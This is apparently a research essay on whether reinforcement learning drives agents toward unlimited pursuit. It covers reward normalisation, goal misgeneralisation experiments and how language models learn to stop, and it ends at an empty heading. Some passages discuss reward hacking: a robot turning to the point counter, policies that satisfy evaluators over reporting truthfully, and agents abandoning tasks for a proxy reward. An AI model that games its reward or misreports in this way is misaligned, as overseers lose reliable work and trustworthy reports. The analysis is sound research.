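When rewards can take many values, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a group of eight in which seven answers earn the same reward and one earns slightly more. However small the difference, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it had been the only success. (The figure is 2.47 instead of 2.65 because of a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division preserves only which reward is larger.

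A bounded reward can therefore keep pushing a policy to get more. The following calculation is a derivation from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 − e^(−n) for collecting n pieces of rubbish. The tenth piece then adds less than 0.0001. Suppose also that in a group of eight attempts, the robot collects n pieces four times and n + 1 pieces four times. As with Adam, programmers usually add a small constant to the number they divide by, here the standard deviation, so the last column includes a typical value, 0.000001:

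| Pieces collected | Difference in reward | Advantage of one more, without division | With division | With division and the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.0043 | 0.0021 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 11 | 0.000029 | 0.000014 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 15 or 16 | 0.00000019 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 20 or 21 | 0.0000000013 | 0.0000000007 | 1 | 0.0007 |

Without the division, the push for an eleventh piece is about 20,000 times weaker than the push for the first, but with it the two are almost equally strong. The push still ends, for reasons unrelated to how much rubbish the owner wants collected. The constant ends it around the fifteenth piece, and rounding has a similar effect because 32-bit arithmetic gives a reward of exactly 1 from the eighteenth piece onwards.

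Now suppose the reward rises to 1 at ten pieces and stays there. Attempts that collect ten, eleven or fifty pieces all earn 1, so every advantage is zero, with or without the division. With a homeostatic reward such as −(n − 10)², ten pieces earn 0 and eleven earn −1. In a group split evenly between the two, collecting the eleventh piece has an advantage of −1, which makes the robot more likely to stop at ten.

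For the rising reward, a full-strength push also requires that the robot sometimes collects the extra piece. If it does so in one attempt out of a hundred, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include a success. Once it almost always collects eleven pieces, the groups again contain no differences in reward, and the push resumes only when the robot happens to try twelve.

Other influences on the reward must also be small. Suppose battery use also affects the reward, giving it a standard deviation of about 0.01 between attempts. The average advantage of an eleventh piece then falls from 1 to about 0.0014.

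Random errors in the reward weaken the push in the same way, and GRPO also magnifies the errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates can grow in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved training when the rewards were noisy scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. If a flat reward contains random errors, the advantages stay about as large but have random signs, so the policy drifts without any consistent push toward more reward.

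Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that small bounded rewards can have a full-strength effect in practice. Wang used GRPO to train language models as agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. It also earned a small reward at each step where it predicted its next observation better than it had predicted the previous one. These small rewards totaled at most 0.1 points per attempt.

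When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward came from the predictions, and the division raised them to full strength. The agents learned to predict their next observation almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. They had found what Wang calls a dark room, after a philosophical puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises would not retreat to a completely predictable place. Making the prediction reward up to ten times smaller hardly mattered:

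| Weight of the prediction reward | Typical size of the largest advantages | Tasks completed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1% |

When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the prediction reward. A different signal, which soon reached its maximum in every attempt, did not cause a collapse either. The calculation for a flat reward would predict this. The experiments support the account of how the push works, but not the prediction that a robot would collect more and more, because they did not involve collecting a growing quantity of anything.

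### Equally good actions

When several actions earn the same reward, training need not settle on just one. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves this for a simple method in which a critic estimates the total future reward each action leads to, and an actor adds a multiple of that estimate to the action's logit.

Unlike the policy gradient formula above, this update does not include the factor π(a). Suppose two actions each earn 1 point, a third earns nothing, and the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy gradient raises the logits of the two good actions by 0.06 and 0.03, so the more likely action's lead over the other grows. The actor-critic update adds the same amount to both, so the first stays twice as likely as the second while the third action's probability shrinks toward zero. If all the logits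 start at zero, the two good actions stay equally likely.

In tasks with many steps, the critic's estimates contain errors, and two actions that are equally good in the end may look different during training. Hu and colleagues proved that the policy still stays near the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses evenly among all the best actions in each situation. With high probability, the KL divergence between the two never exceeds

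log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The limit does not grow with the length of training. The method needs no entropy bonus, no penalty on the weights and no random exploration beyond the policy's own choices.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that computes its logits from a single layer of weights, all starting at zero. The rewards and the changes from one situation to the next must also follow linear formulas, and at least one optimal policy must be able to get from any situation to any other. Hu and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to more general settings, which would include deep networks.

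The limit is also loose. With two equally good actions in a single situation and γ = 0.5, it is 4.7, which allows the probability of one action to fall as low as one in 48,000. At γ = 0.9, a more typical value, the limit is about 101 and allows probabilities that are practically zero. The theorem therefore rules out a policy that drops one of the best actions completely, but not one that almost always chooses the same action.

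For the robot, this bias matters only if stopping and continuing are equally good. If an eleventh piece of rubbish earns even slightly more than stopping at ten, stopping is not among the best actions, and the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will keep choosing it. If the reward is flat above ten pieces, both are among the best actions, and the bias is towards a robot that sometimes stops and sometimes carries on. To make it stop reliably, the developer would need to penalise carrying on.

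## Does sharper behaviour mean more pursuit?

Premise 3 is that extreme parameters mean extreme behaviour, and premise 4 is that extreme behaviour means unlimited pursuit. We can test both using an agent that counts what it has collected, because its training can include examples of stopping.

### An agent that should stop at ten

Suppose the agent sees only the number of items it holds, n, and chooses whether to continue or stop. In its training examples, the correct choice is to continue at 0 to 9 items and to stop at 10, 11 and 12. If the agent is a linear model, it gives continuing a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). By the maximum-margin theorem, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches

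score = s × (19 − 2n)

where the scale s keeps growing. The score is zero at 9.5, halfway between the last "continue" and the first "stop". The probability of continuing is then:

| Scale s | At 9 items | At 10 items | At 12 items | At 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 10^(−860) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 10^(−2581) |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10^(−22) | 10^(−8603) |

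Training does make the behaviour extreme, in that the agent becomes nearly certain to make one choice, but at ten items that choice is to stop. The agent also stops at 1,000 items, a number it never saw in training, because its choice depends on a straight line that is positive at 9 items and negative at 10, and that line keeps falling as the number grows.

Sharper behaviour can even mean less pursuit. Suppose stopping lasts only one turn, after which the agent chooses again. At s = 1, it takes an eleventh item within a few turns and a twelfth about twenty turns later. After 1,000 turns, it will probably hold 13 or 14 items. At s = 10, it will still hold exactly ten about 96% of the time.

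The boundary can't drift away from ten as training continues, whether or not the network is linear. A wrong choice on any training example adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Once the total loss over the thirteen examples is below 0.69, the agent must be choosing correctly on all of them, and it will continue to do so as long as the loss keeps falling. If the examples had all been labelled "continue", the same process would have made the agent more and more certain to continue. When the loss can approach its minimum but never reach it, training keeps making the agent more certain of the choices labelled correct, which for a language model include ending its answer.

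However, the labels do not determine what a deep network does at 1,000 items. Suppose a network adds 5 × max(0, n − 12) to the score above. The extra term is zero on every training example, so it has no effect on the loss. At s = 1, the score at 1,000 items is +2,959, and the agent continues with near certainty. More training helps in this case, because the extra term gets no gradient and stays the same size while s grows. Once s passes 2.5, the agent stops at 1,000 again. But a network could learn some combination of terms that fits all thirteen examples, grows with s, and turns positive again at 50.

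### When the items always ran out at ten

Now suppose that every room in training held exactly ten items. The agent sees its count and a signal that is 1 when another item is in sight and 0 otherwise. It continues while it has 0 to 9 items and more are in sight, and stops when it has 10 and none are in sight. Both "stop at ten" and "take all there are" fit these examples perfectly. In a room with 1,000 items, an agent following the first rule would take ten, and an agent following the second would take all 1,000.

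The loss can't choose between them, since it approaches zero either way. For a linear model, the choice falls to the implicit bias of the optimiser and to the way the inputs are represented. With gradient descent and a signal of 1, the maximum-margin solution is proportional to

score = 3 + 32 × signal − 2n

At nine items with another in sight, the bracketed sum is 17, and at ten with none in sight it is −17, so both examples are equally far from the boundary. If another item is still in sight at ten, the sum is 15 and the agent continues. It stops at 18 items, but neither rule gives that number and it has no significance in the training data.

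Changing the strength of the signal, or the optimiser, gives different answers:

| Optimiser | Signal when an item is in sight | Items taken from a room of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.1 | 10 |
| Gradient descent | 1 | 18 |
| Gradient descent | 10 | 20 |
| Adam | 1 | 13 |

Training converges to these values, which are calculated from the Euclidean margin for gradient descent and the max-norm margin for Adam. A strong signal can separate the examples with a small weight, so a bias towards small weights makes the agent rely more on the signal and less on its count.

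None of these agents takes everything, because each was trained on one example of stopping at ten. If each training episode had ended with the tenth item, the agent would never have had to choose at ten, and every example would be labelled "continue". The maximum-margin solution would then ignore the count, and the agent would continue at 1,000. Longer training would make it more certain to do so. The inference from loss to unlimited pursuit is correct in this case, but because the training data contain no example of stopping. Adding a single example labelled "stop", with ten items held and an eleventh in sight, would move the boundary back to between nine and ten.

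Developers who want a counting agent can put an eleventh item in the room, but such an example is not always available. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. In the simplest case, a weather reporter sees temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and has to say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. One possible agent reports what it believes, and another gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge correct. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both agents do equally well there. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. Their theorem does not give the probability of getting the other one, which again depends on the training algorithm's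 bias.

### How a learned value can keep rising

Some agents choose actions by estimating the value of the resulting situation. If that estimate rises with quantity throughout training, it may keep rising beyond the quantities the agent has seen.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the range of the training data, in any direction away from the origin. In experiments, networks of various depths and widths did the same. Suppose, as an idealisation, that such a network learns the value of holding n items exactly, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the last line forever:

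| True value of n items | Range seen in training | Estimated value of 1,000 items | Effect of one more item |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, levelling off at 10 | 0 to 10 | 1,000 | +1 |
| n, levelling off at 10 | 0 to 12 | 10 | 0 |
| −(n − 10)² | 0 to 12 | −2,968 | −3 |

In the first line, ten items are enough, but training never went beyond ten. An agent that always picks the higher estimate would collect items without limit. In the last line, the estimate is far from the true value of −980,100, but the agent still stops. These networks could be trained with squared error, which reaches zero here with finite weights. So unlimited pursuit can come from a loss whose minimum training can reach, and reliable stopping doesn't require such a loss.

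The second line is fragile. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small ReLU network on samples of x² and found errors of up to 0.27 even within the training range, falling to zero only at isolated points. A learned plateau will rarely be perfectly flat. An agent that always picks the higher estimate never stops if the plateau slopes upwards by 0.001 per item, and stops at once if it slopes downwards by the same amount. Smoother activation functions don't necessarily help. Rocha and colleagues found that a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one.

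Other network designs extrapolate differently. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that an infinitely wide network with at least one normalisation layer has bounded output, even far from the training data. They found similar behaviour in networks of ordinary width. This would prevent an estimated value of 1,000 from growing to a million and beyond, but it would not guarantee satiation, since a bounded value can still rise slightly with every item.

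With complicated inputs such as photographs, predictions often drift towards a constant instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), using eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs generally moved towards the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss if the input were ignored. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed biases largely determined the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

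The counting agent's best blind guess is a 0.77 probability of "continue", because 10 of its 13 training examples have that label. If it saw its hoard as a photograph instead of a number, a picture of 1,000 items might therefore make it less certain and more likely to continue than a picture of twelve. Kang and colleagues point out that developers can choose a training objective that makes the blind guess safe. They trained classifiers to predict a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, picking one at random earns −3.5 on average, so a model that falls back on average rewards abstains.

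A rising estimate also has to affect what the agent does. In actor-critic methods, the actor can run without the critic's estimates once training ends. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actor and critic on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin beside a wall. They then made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going.

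### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Reward is another goal that fits the training data. If the rubbish-collecting robot earned a point for every wrapper, "collect wrappers" and "obtain reward" would have led to the same actions throughout training. Later, they could lead to very different ones. Once the floor was clean, a robot that pursued reward might stop looking for wrappers and turn to the device that counts the points.

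The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against expecting this outcome. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He thinks policy gradient methods will not usually produce one. In these methods, reward determines how much training strengthens the computations that led to an action, but the policy need not see reward or think about it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the agent must want.

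Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as a tendency to grab rubbish in the centre of its view. Turner asks why the robot would press the button if it later worked out what the button does. Its training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button. If the robot already cares about putting rubbish away, it also has a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

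An obvious objection is that training selects policies that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, he adds, and did not produce creatures that mainly try to maximise it. He also rejects an appeal to the theorems on which reinforcement learning converges to the best possible policy. They assume that training takes account of every action, whereas a real agent need never try the ones that lead to the button. (By the same logic, he says, people would have to become drug addicts if a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world.)

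The selection argument has a stronger form, though, because reward rarely matches the task perfectly. Suppose a camera counts the wrappers but misses those behind the sofa. In an hour, a robot that collects wrappers wherever they lie picks up ten and earns eight points, while one that collects only where the camera can see earns ten. Training would tend to favour the second robot, even if neither ever happened to discover the button, because the discrepancy comes up every day. The robot could learn a separate habit for each flaw in the scoring. But a policy that understood the world well enough to predict what the camera will count could handle all the flaws at once, including new ones. Of two policies that training can reach, it is normally more likely to produce the one with the higher reward.

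Turner thinks this gives a reason why something should happen but doesn't explain how it would, since each update builds on the computations already present. But he grants that if an agent trains on many different tasks, all of them might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task's own habits are strengthened only now and then. He also expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary motive. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, and he had not tried to analyse pretrained language models.

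Even that limit leaves a gap, because a simple training method can produce a policy that itself learns or plans. Take a slot machine with two arms. One pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and after each pull there is a 1% chance that they swap places. A network with no memory and no inputs can only learn a fixed preference, but one that sees its recent payouts can learn to change arms after repeated failures. If it has had a long run of payouts, the best time to change is after five failures in a row, when the probability that the arms have swapped passes one half. A policy gradient method can train a network to do this, and the network continues to do it after its parameters are frozen. The trained policy then adjusts its behaviour to obtain reward, although the method that produced it contains no plan for doing so.

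*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed to make this kind of adjustment. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected more and more negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward. This fits Turner's account, since following had accompanied reward in training and the agent learned to follow. It also fits the slot machine result, because a network needs to check its reward when the machine's arms keep swapping, while this agent had little need to when it trained with the expert.

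The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether training contains many situations in which keeping track of reward works better than sticking to familiar habits. Today's language models train on many kinds of tasks with imperfect scoring, which is closer to what the critics describe than a single maze is.

A policy that pursued reward would not necessarily pursue it without limit. An agent that earns its only point by stopping at ten items would stop at ten. The danger is that a limit on the items may not limit the reward. If the agent can start a new room after each success, or alter the counter, a goal of "as much reward as possible" has no natural end, even though ten items are always enough in each room.

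### Which goal agents learn in experiments

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. CoinRun is the best-known case. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the reward equally well. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

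Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out which goal an agent ends up pursuing and why. Their agents moved through small mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained one point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They trained twelve agents on a single object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

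The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, even though their training hadn't covered how to choose between them. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs that hadn't been used to calculate the scores.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the second object had nothing in common with the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one. The order of the two stages could then change the agent's final preferences considerably. (In an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem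 over a red line 89% of the time, so colour can win too.)

Brown and Young also built a simple model of how these preferences form, and fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. In the model, the value v of the training object grows at a rate proportional to

(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p)

where p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is the probability of reaching the object and τ is the strength of an entropy bonus. As in the earlier examples, v grows without limit if there is no bonus and settles, here at 1/τ, if there is one. Other objects gain value in proportion to how similar they are to the training object. For example, if v reaches 5 and another object is half as similar, its value reaches 2.5, and the agent goes to it 92% of the time when it is alone in the maze.

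In this model, sharpening spreads beyond the training data, as one might expect from premise 3, but it spreads to similar objects rather than to larger amounts. Every episode ended when the agent reached one object, so the experiment could not test whether any agent would have pursued a second. Each agent also came from a single training run, and all used the same kind of network.

### When the amount changes

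The Keys and Chests game is closer to a test of how much an agent pursues. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

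This resembles the room where the items always ran out. When keys are scarce, "collect as many keys as there are chests" and "collect all the keys" lead to similar behaviour, and the agent learned something closer to the second rule.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much contrary evidence it takes to change this. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, like the test mazes. They also built two games in which a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in a corner in one game and on a dish in the other.

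In their theory, a small share may not be enough. If the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1 and the revealing mazes make up 1% of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore end with that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead studied training that minimises the worst-case regret, which is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. An adversary looks for mazes where the regret is large. If the mouse runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else. A policy that gets within 0.01 of the best result against a perfect adversary also gets within 0.01 of the best average reward in any mixture of the available mazes.

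With ordinary training, the agents hoarded keys until roughly 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. The corner game needed about the same share of revealing mazes, and the dish game needed about 1%. Regret-based training usually needed a smaller share. Its strongest version, which could edit mazes and knew the highest reward available in each, worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing. But when it had to estimate the highest reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. There were so few chests that the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

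In these experiments, the same learning algorithm produced agents that hoarded keys and agents that did not, depending on the mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training for much longer in the dish game. This made ordinary training slightly more robust, whereas it should have made it less robust if more optimisation led to more pursuit of the wrong goal. Their theory would predict this result, because a policy closer to the best average performance has less room to fail in the revealing mazes. Without any revealing mazes, longer training would have no such failures to correct.

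Shah and colleagues describe three more cases in which an amount matters. In one, they trained an agent on a game where it picks up apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and the test episodes lasted 200. In the test, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to see the monsters disappear, collected shields no faster than an agent moving at random.

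In another game, the agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned continuously, without separate training and test periods. At first it chopped down nearly everything and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when seven or more trees were standing. Chopping any tree still earned reward, but chopping the last few lost the agent more reward later, which was enough for it to learn to leave them alone.

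The third case involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues showed it ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. Given a sum with three unknowns, it asked three questions and then answered, so it had not just learned to stop after two. Given a sum with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?". The model learned this from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters, so the result concerns how a rule extends to new numbers of unknowns rather than what gradient descent does.

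The key-collecting and question-asking experiments tested agents on amounts only slightly larger than those they had seen in training. None of these studies trained an agent to stop at a particular number and then offered it hundreds of times as many items. The standard work on goal misgeneralisation includes no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes never had more than ten keys, so an agent that would have stopped at 18 would have looked the same as one that would never have stopped.

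## How models learn to stop

The counting agent learned to stop because its training data included examples of stopping. Every text that a language model trains on provides such an example, because developers mark the end of the text with a special end-of-output token, which appears nowhere else. The model computes a logit for this token at every position. When the model outputs the token, the program running the model ends the output. Cross-entropy therefore trains the model to stop in the same way that it trains the model to produce any other token.

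Suppose a training example answers a question with "Paris" and then ends. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.2 after "Paris", training pushes its logit up by 0.8. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.01 in the middle of a sentence, training pushes its logit down by 0.01. With more training, the probability of stopping approaches 1 after the complete answer and 0 in mid-sentence, without reaching either. Every language model that finishes its answers has therefore learned to stop from a loss whose minimum is never reached.

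Some texts are also the beginnings of longer texts. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) show in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that the correct probability of stopping after such a text is the share of texts with that beginning that end there. Finite logits can match this share, as in the example of "doctor" and "lawyer".

### Does the output always end?

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that an output is certain to end if the numbers from which the model computes its logits stay within fixed limits. The logits then stay within limits too, so softmax gives the end token a probability of at least some ε above zero at every step. The chance that the output is still going after n steps is at most

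(1 − ε)^n

which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, the chance of passing 10,000 steps is at most about 0.00005.

A model's output can go on forever even if the probability of stopping is above zero at every step. Du and colleagues give the example of a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a running state. The state grows by 1 with each token, and the probability of stopping falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on, so quickly that the output has a 30% chance of never ending. If the probability instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the output is certain to end, because these numbers add up to infinity.

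Du and colleagues also proved that any transformer with a fixed number of layers is certain to end its output. Attention takes a weighted average of numbers from earlier tokens, which cannot exceed the largest of those numbers, so a longer text cannot push the logits beyond fixed limits.

The guarantee can be very weak, however, because ε may be tiny. The next table treats all the other tokens as a single alternative and supposes that its logit always exceeds the end token's by the same gap:

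| Gap between the logits | Probability of stopping, ε | Chance of passing 10,000 steps | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.64 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.99998 | 490 million |
| 40 | 4 × 10^(−18) | almost 1 | 2 × 10^17 |

With a logit gap of 20, an average output would take 56 days to generate at 100 tokens per second. Doubling the weights that compute the logits would raise the gap to 40. Larger parameter values therefore weaken the guarantee, even though they make the model more certain to stop where its training texts ended. A model could also satisfy the theorem by stopping with a probability of 0.001 after every token, whether or not it had answered the question.

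The guarantee also assumes that the program picks each token with the probability the model gives it. Many programs choose only among the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. If the end token always has a probability of 0.3 and another token has 0.7, greedy decoding never ends the output, though random sampling soon would.

Welleck and colleagues found that trained language models can fail to stop in practice. They fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and with greedy decoding, 37.9% of its outputs had not ended after 500 tokens. With one type of small recurrent network, 12% of greedy outputs passed 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Some of the greedy outputs repeated a phrase over and over. When they sampled from the same recurrent network's full probabilities instead, every output ended,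 so the training loss alone cannot explain why the greedy outputs did not end. They also built a version of GPT-2 whose probability of stopping could only rise as the output grew. All of its outputs ended within 500 tokens, but its loss was about 0.26 higher per token.

### How reinforcement learning moves the stopping point

In reinforcement learning, when a model stops can depend on how the training program scales the loss. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then divides the answer's total loss by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

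Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. After 99 tokens, the model can either end its answer with the 100th or continue to 1,000, and it will be wrong either way. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training penalises stopping ten times as heavily as continuing, so the model becomes less likely to stop. If the model would be right either way, the signs reverse and it becomes more likely to stop. Dividing every answer's total by the same constant instead would make the updates from stopping and continuing cancel on average, because length doesn't affect the reward.

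This pressure to write more weakens as answers get longer. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens reduces the penalty per token by 0.009, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces it by only 0.0009.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, giving one point for each correct answer. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by length. But under GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward began to rise more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on test problems much shorter.

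The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it example answers. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may have caused some of this growth.

Other work suggests the size of the effect varies. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it is fairly small in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in a related method, GSPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones during GRPO training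 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That alone is weak evidence, since harder questions could make answers both longer and more often wrong.

### Thinking past the answer

Reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer, often keep reasoning after they have found it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five such models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *DyCon* (2026) reports that the correct answer typically appeared in the first third to half of the reasoning steps.

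Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how extra reasoning affects accuracy. They cut off the reasoning of six open models about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cutoff. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its highest measured value. Answers given after the full reasoning were 9 percentage points less accurate than answers given at that peak.

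The loss in accuracy is probably smaller than this figure suggests, because Guan and colleagues picked the best cut-off point in hindsight. Suppose a piece of reasoning had 33 cut-off points, which is about average, and the model's true accuracy were 50% at every one. With 16 answers at each point, the best point would score about 75% by luck alone, and the full reasoning would appear to lose 25 percentage points. Continuing past the best point can also do little harm. On one set of mathematics problems, Guan and colleagues found that 79% of the tokens came after the best point, but accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

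Some of the extra reasoning is useful, because a model's early answers can be wrong. Min and colleagues tested a rule that ends the reasoning once consecutive trial answers agree. It cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's token use by 91%, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method also checks whether the reasoning has started to repeat itself and whether the model is confident in its answer. It cut token use by an average of 26.2% across the five models without lowering accuracy.

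In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how training might produce unnecessary reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. As accuracy rose, the model used more words associated with checking, both before and after it first reached the correct answer. Successful attempts also repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful attempts at the same question. Since GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same positive advantage, it can reinforce the repeated checks along with the reasoning that found the answer. GRPO's division by length works against this because it favours shorter correct answers.

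To weaken the link between success and extra checking, Wei and colleagues edited successful attempts during training. They cut the reasoning soon after the correct answer appeared, had the model write its final answer from there, and kept the edit only if that answer was still correct. An accepted edit scored 1, an unedited correct attempt 0 and a wrong attempt −1. When updating the model on the original attempt, they left out the reasoning it shared with the edited version, so that training did not penalise the steps leading to the answer. They report that this shortened the reasoning in mathematics, science and programming tasks while preserving performance.

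The habit can be hard to suppress with instructions. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or that set aside a correct answer they were given and start again. This is not good evidence of unlimited pursuit, because a reward for correctness is the same after one check as after ten. Like the flat reward for collecting rubbish, it gives the model no reason to stop early. Most of these models also stop eventually, after an average of about 8,300 reasoning tokens in Guan and colleagues' tests.

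### Stopping too soon

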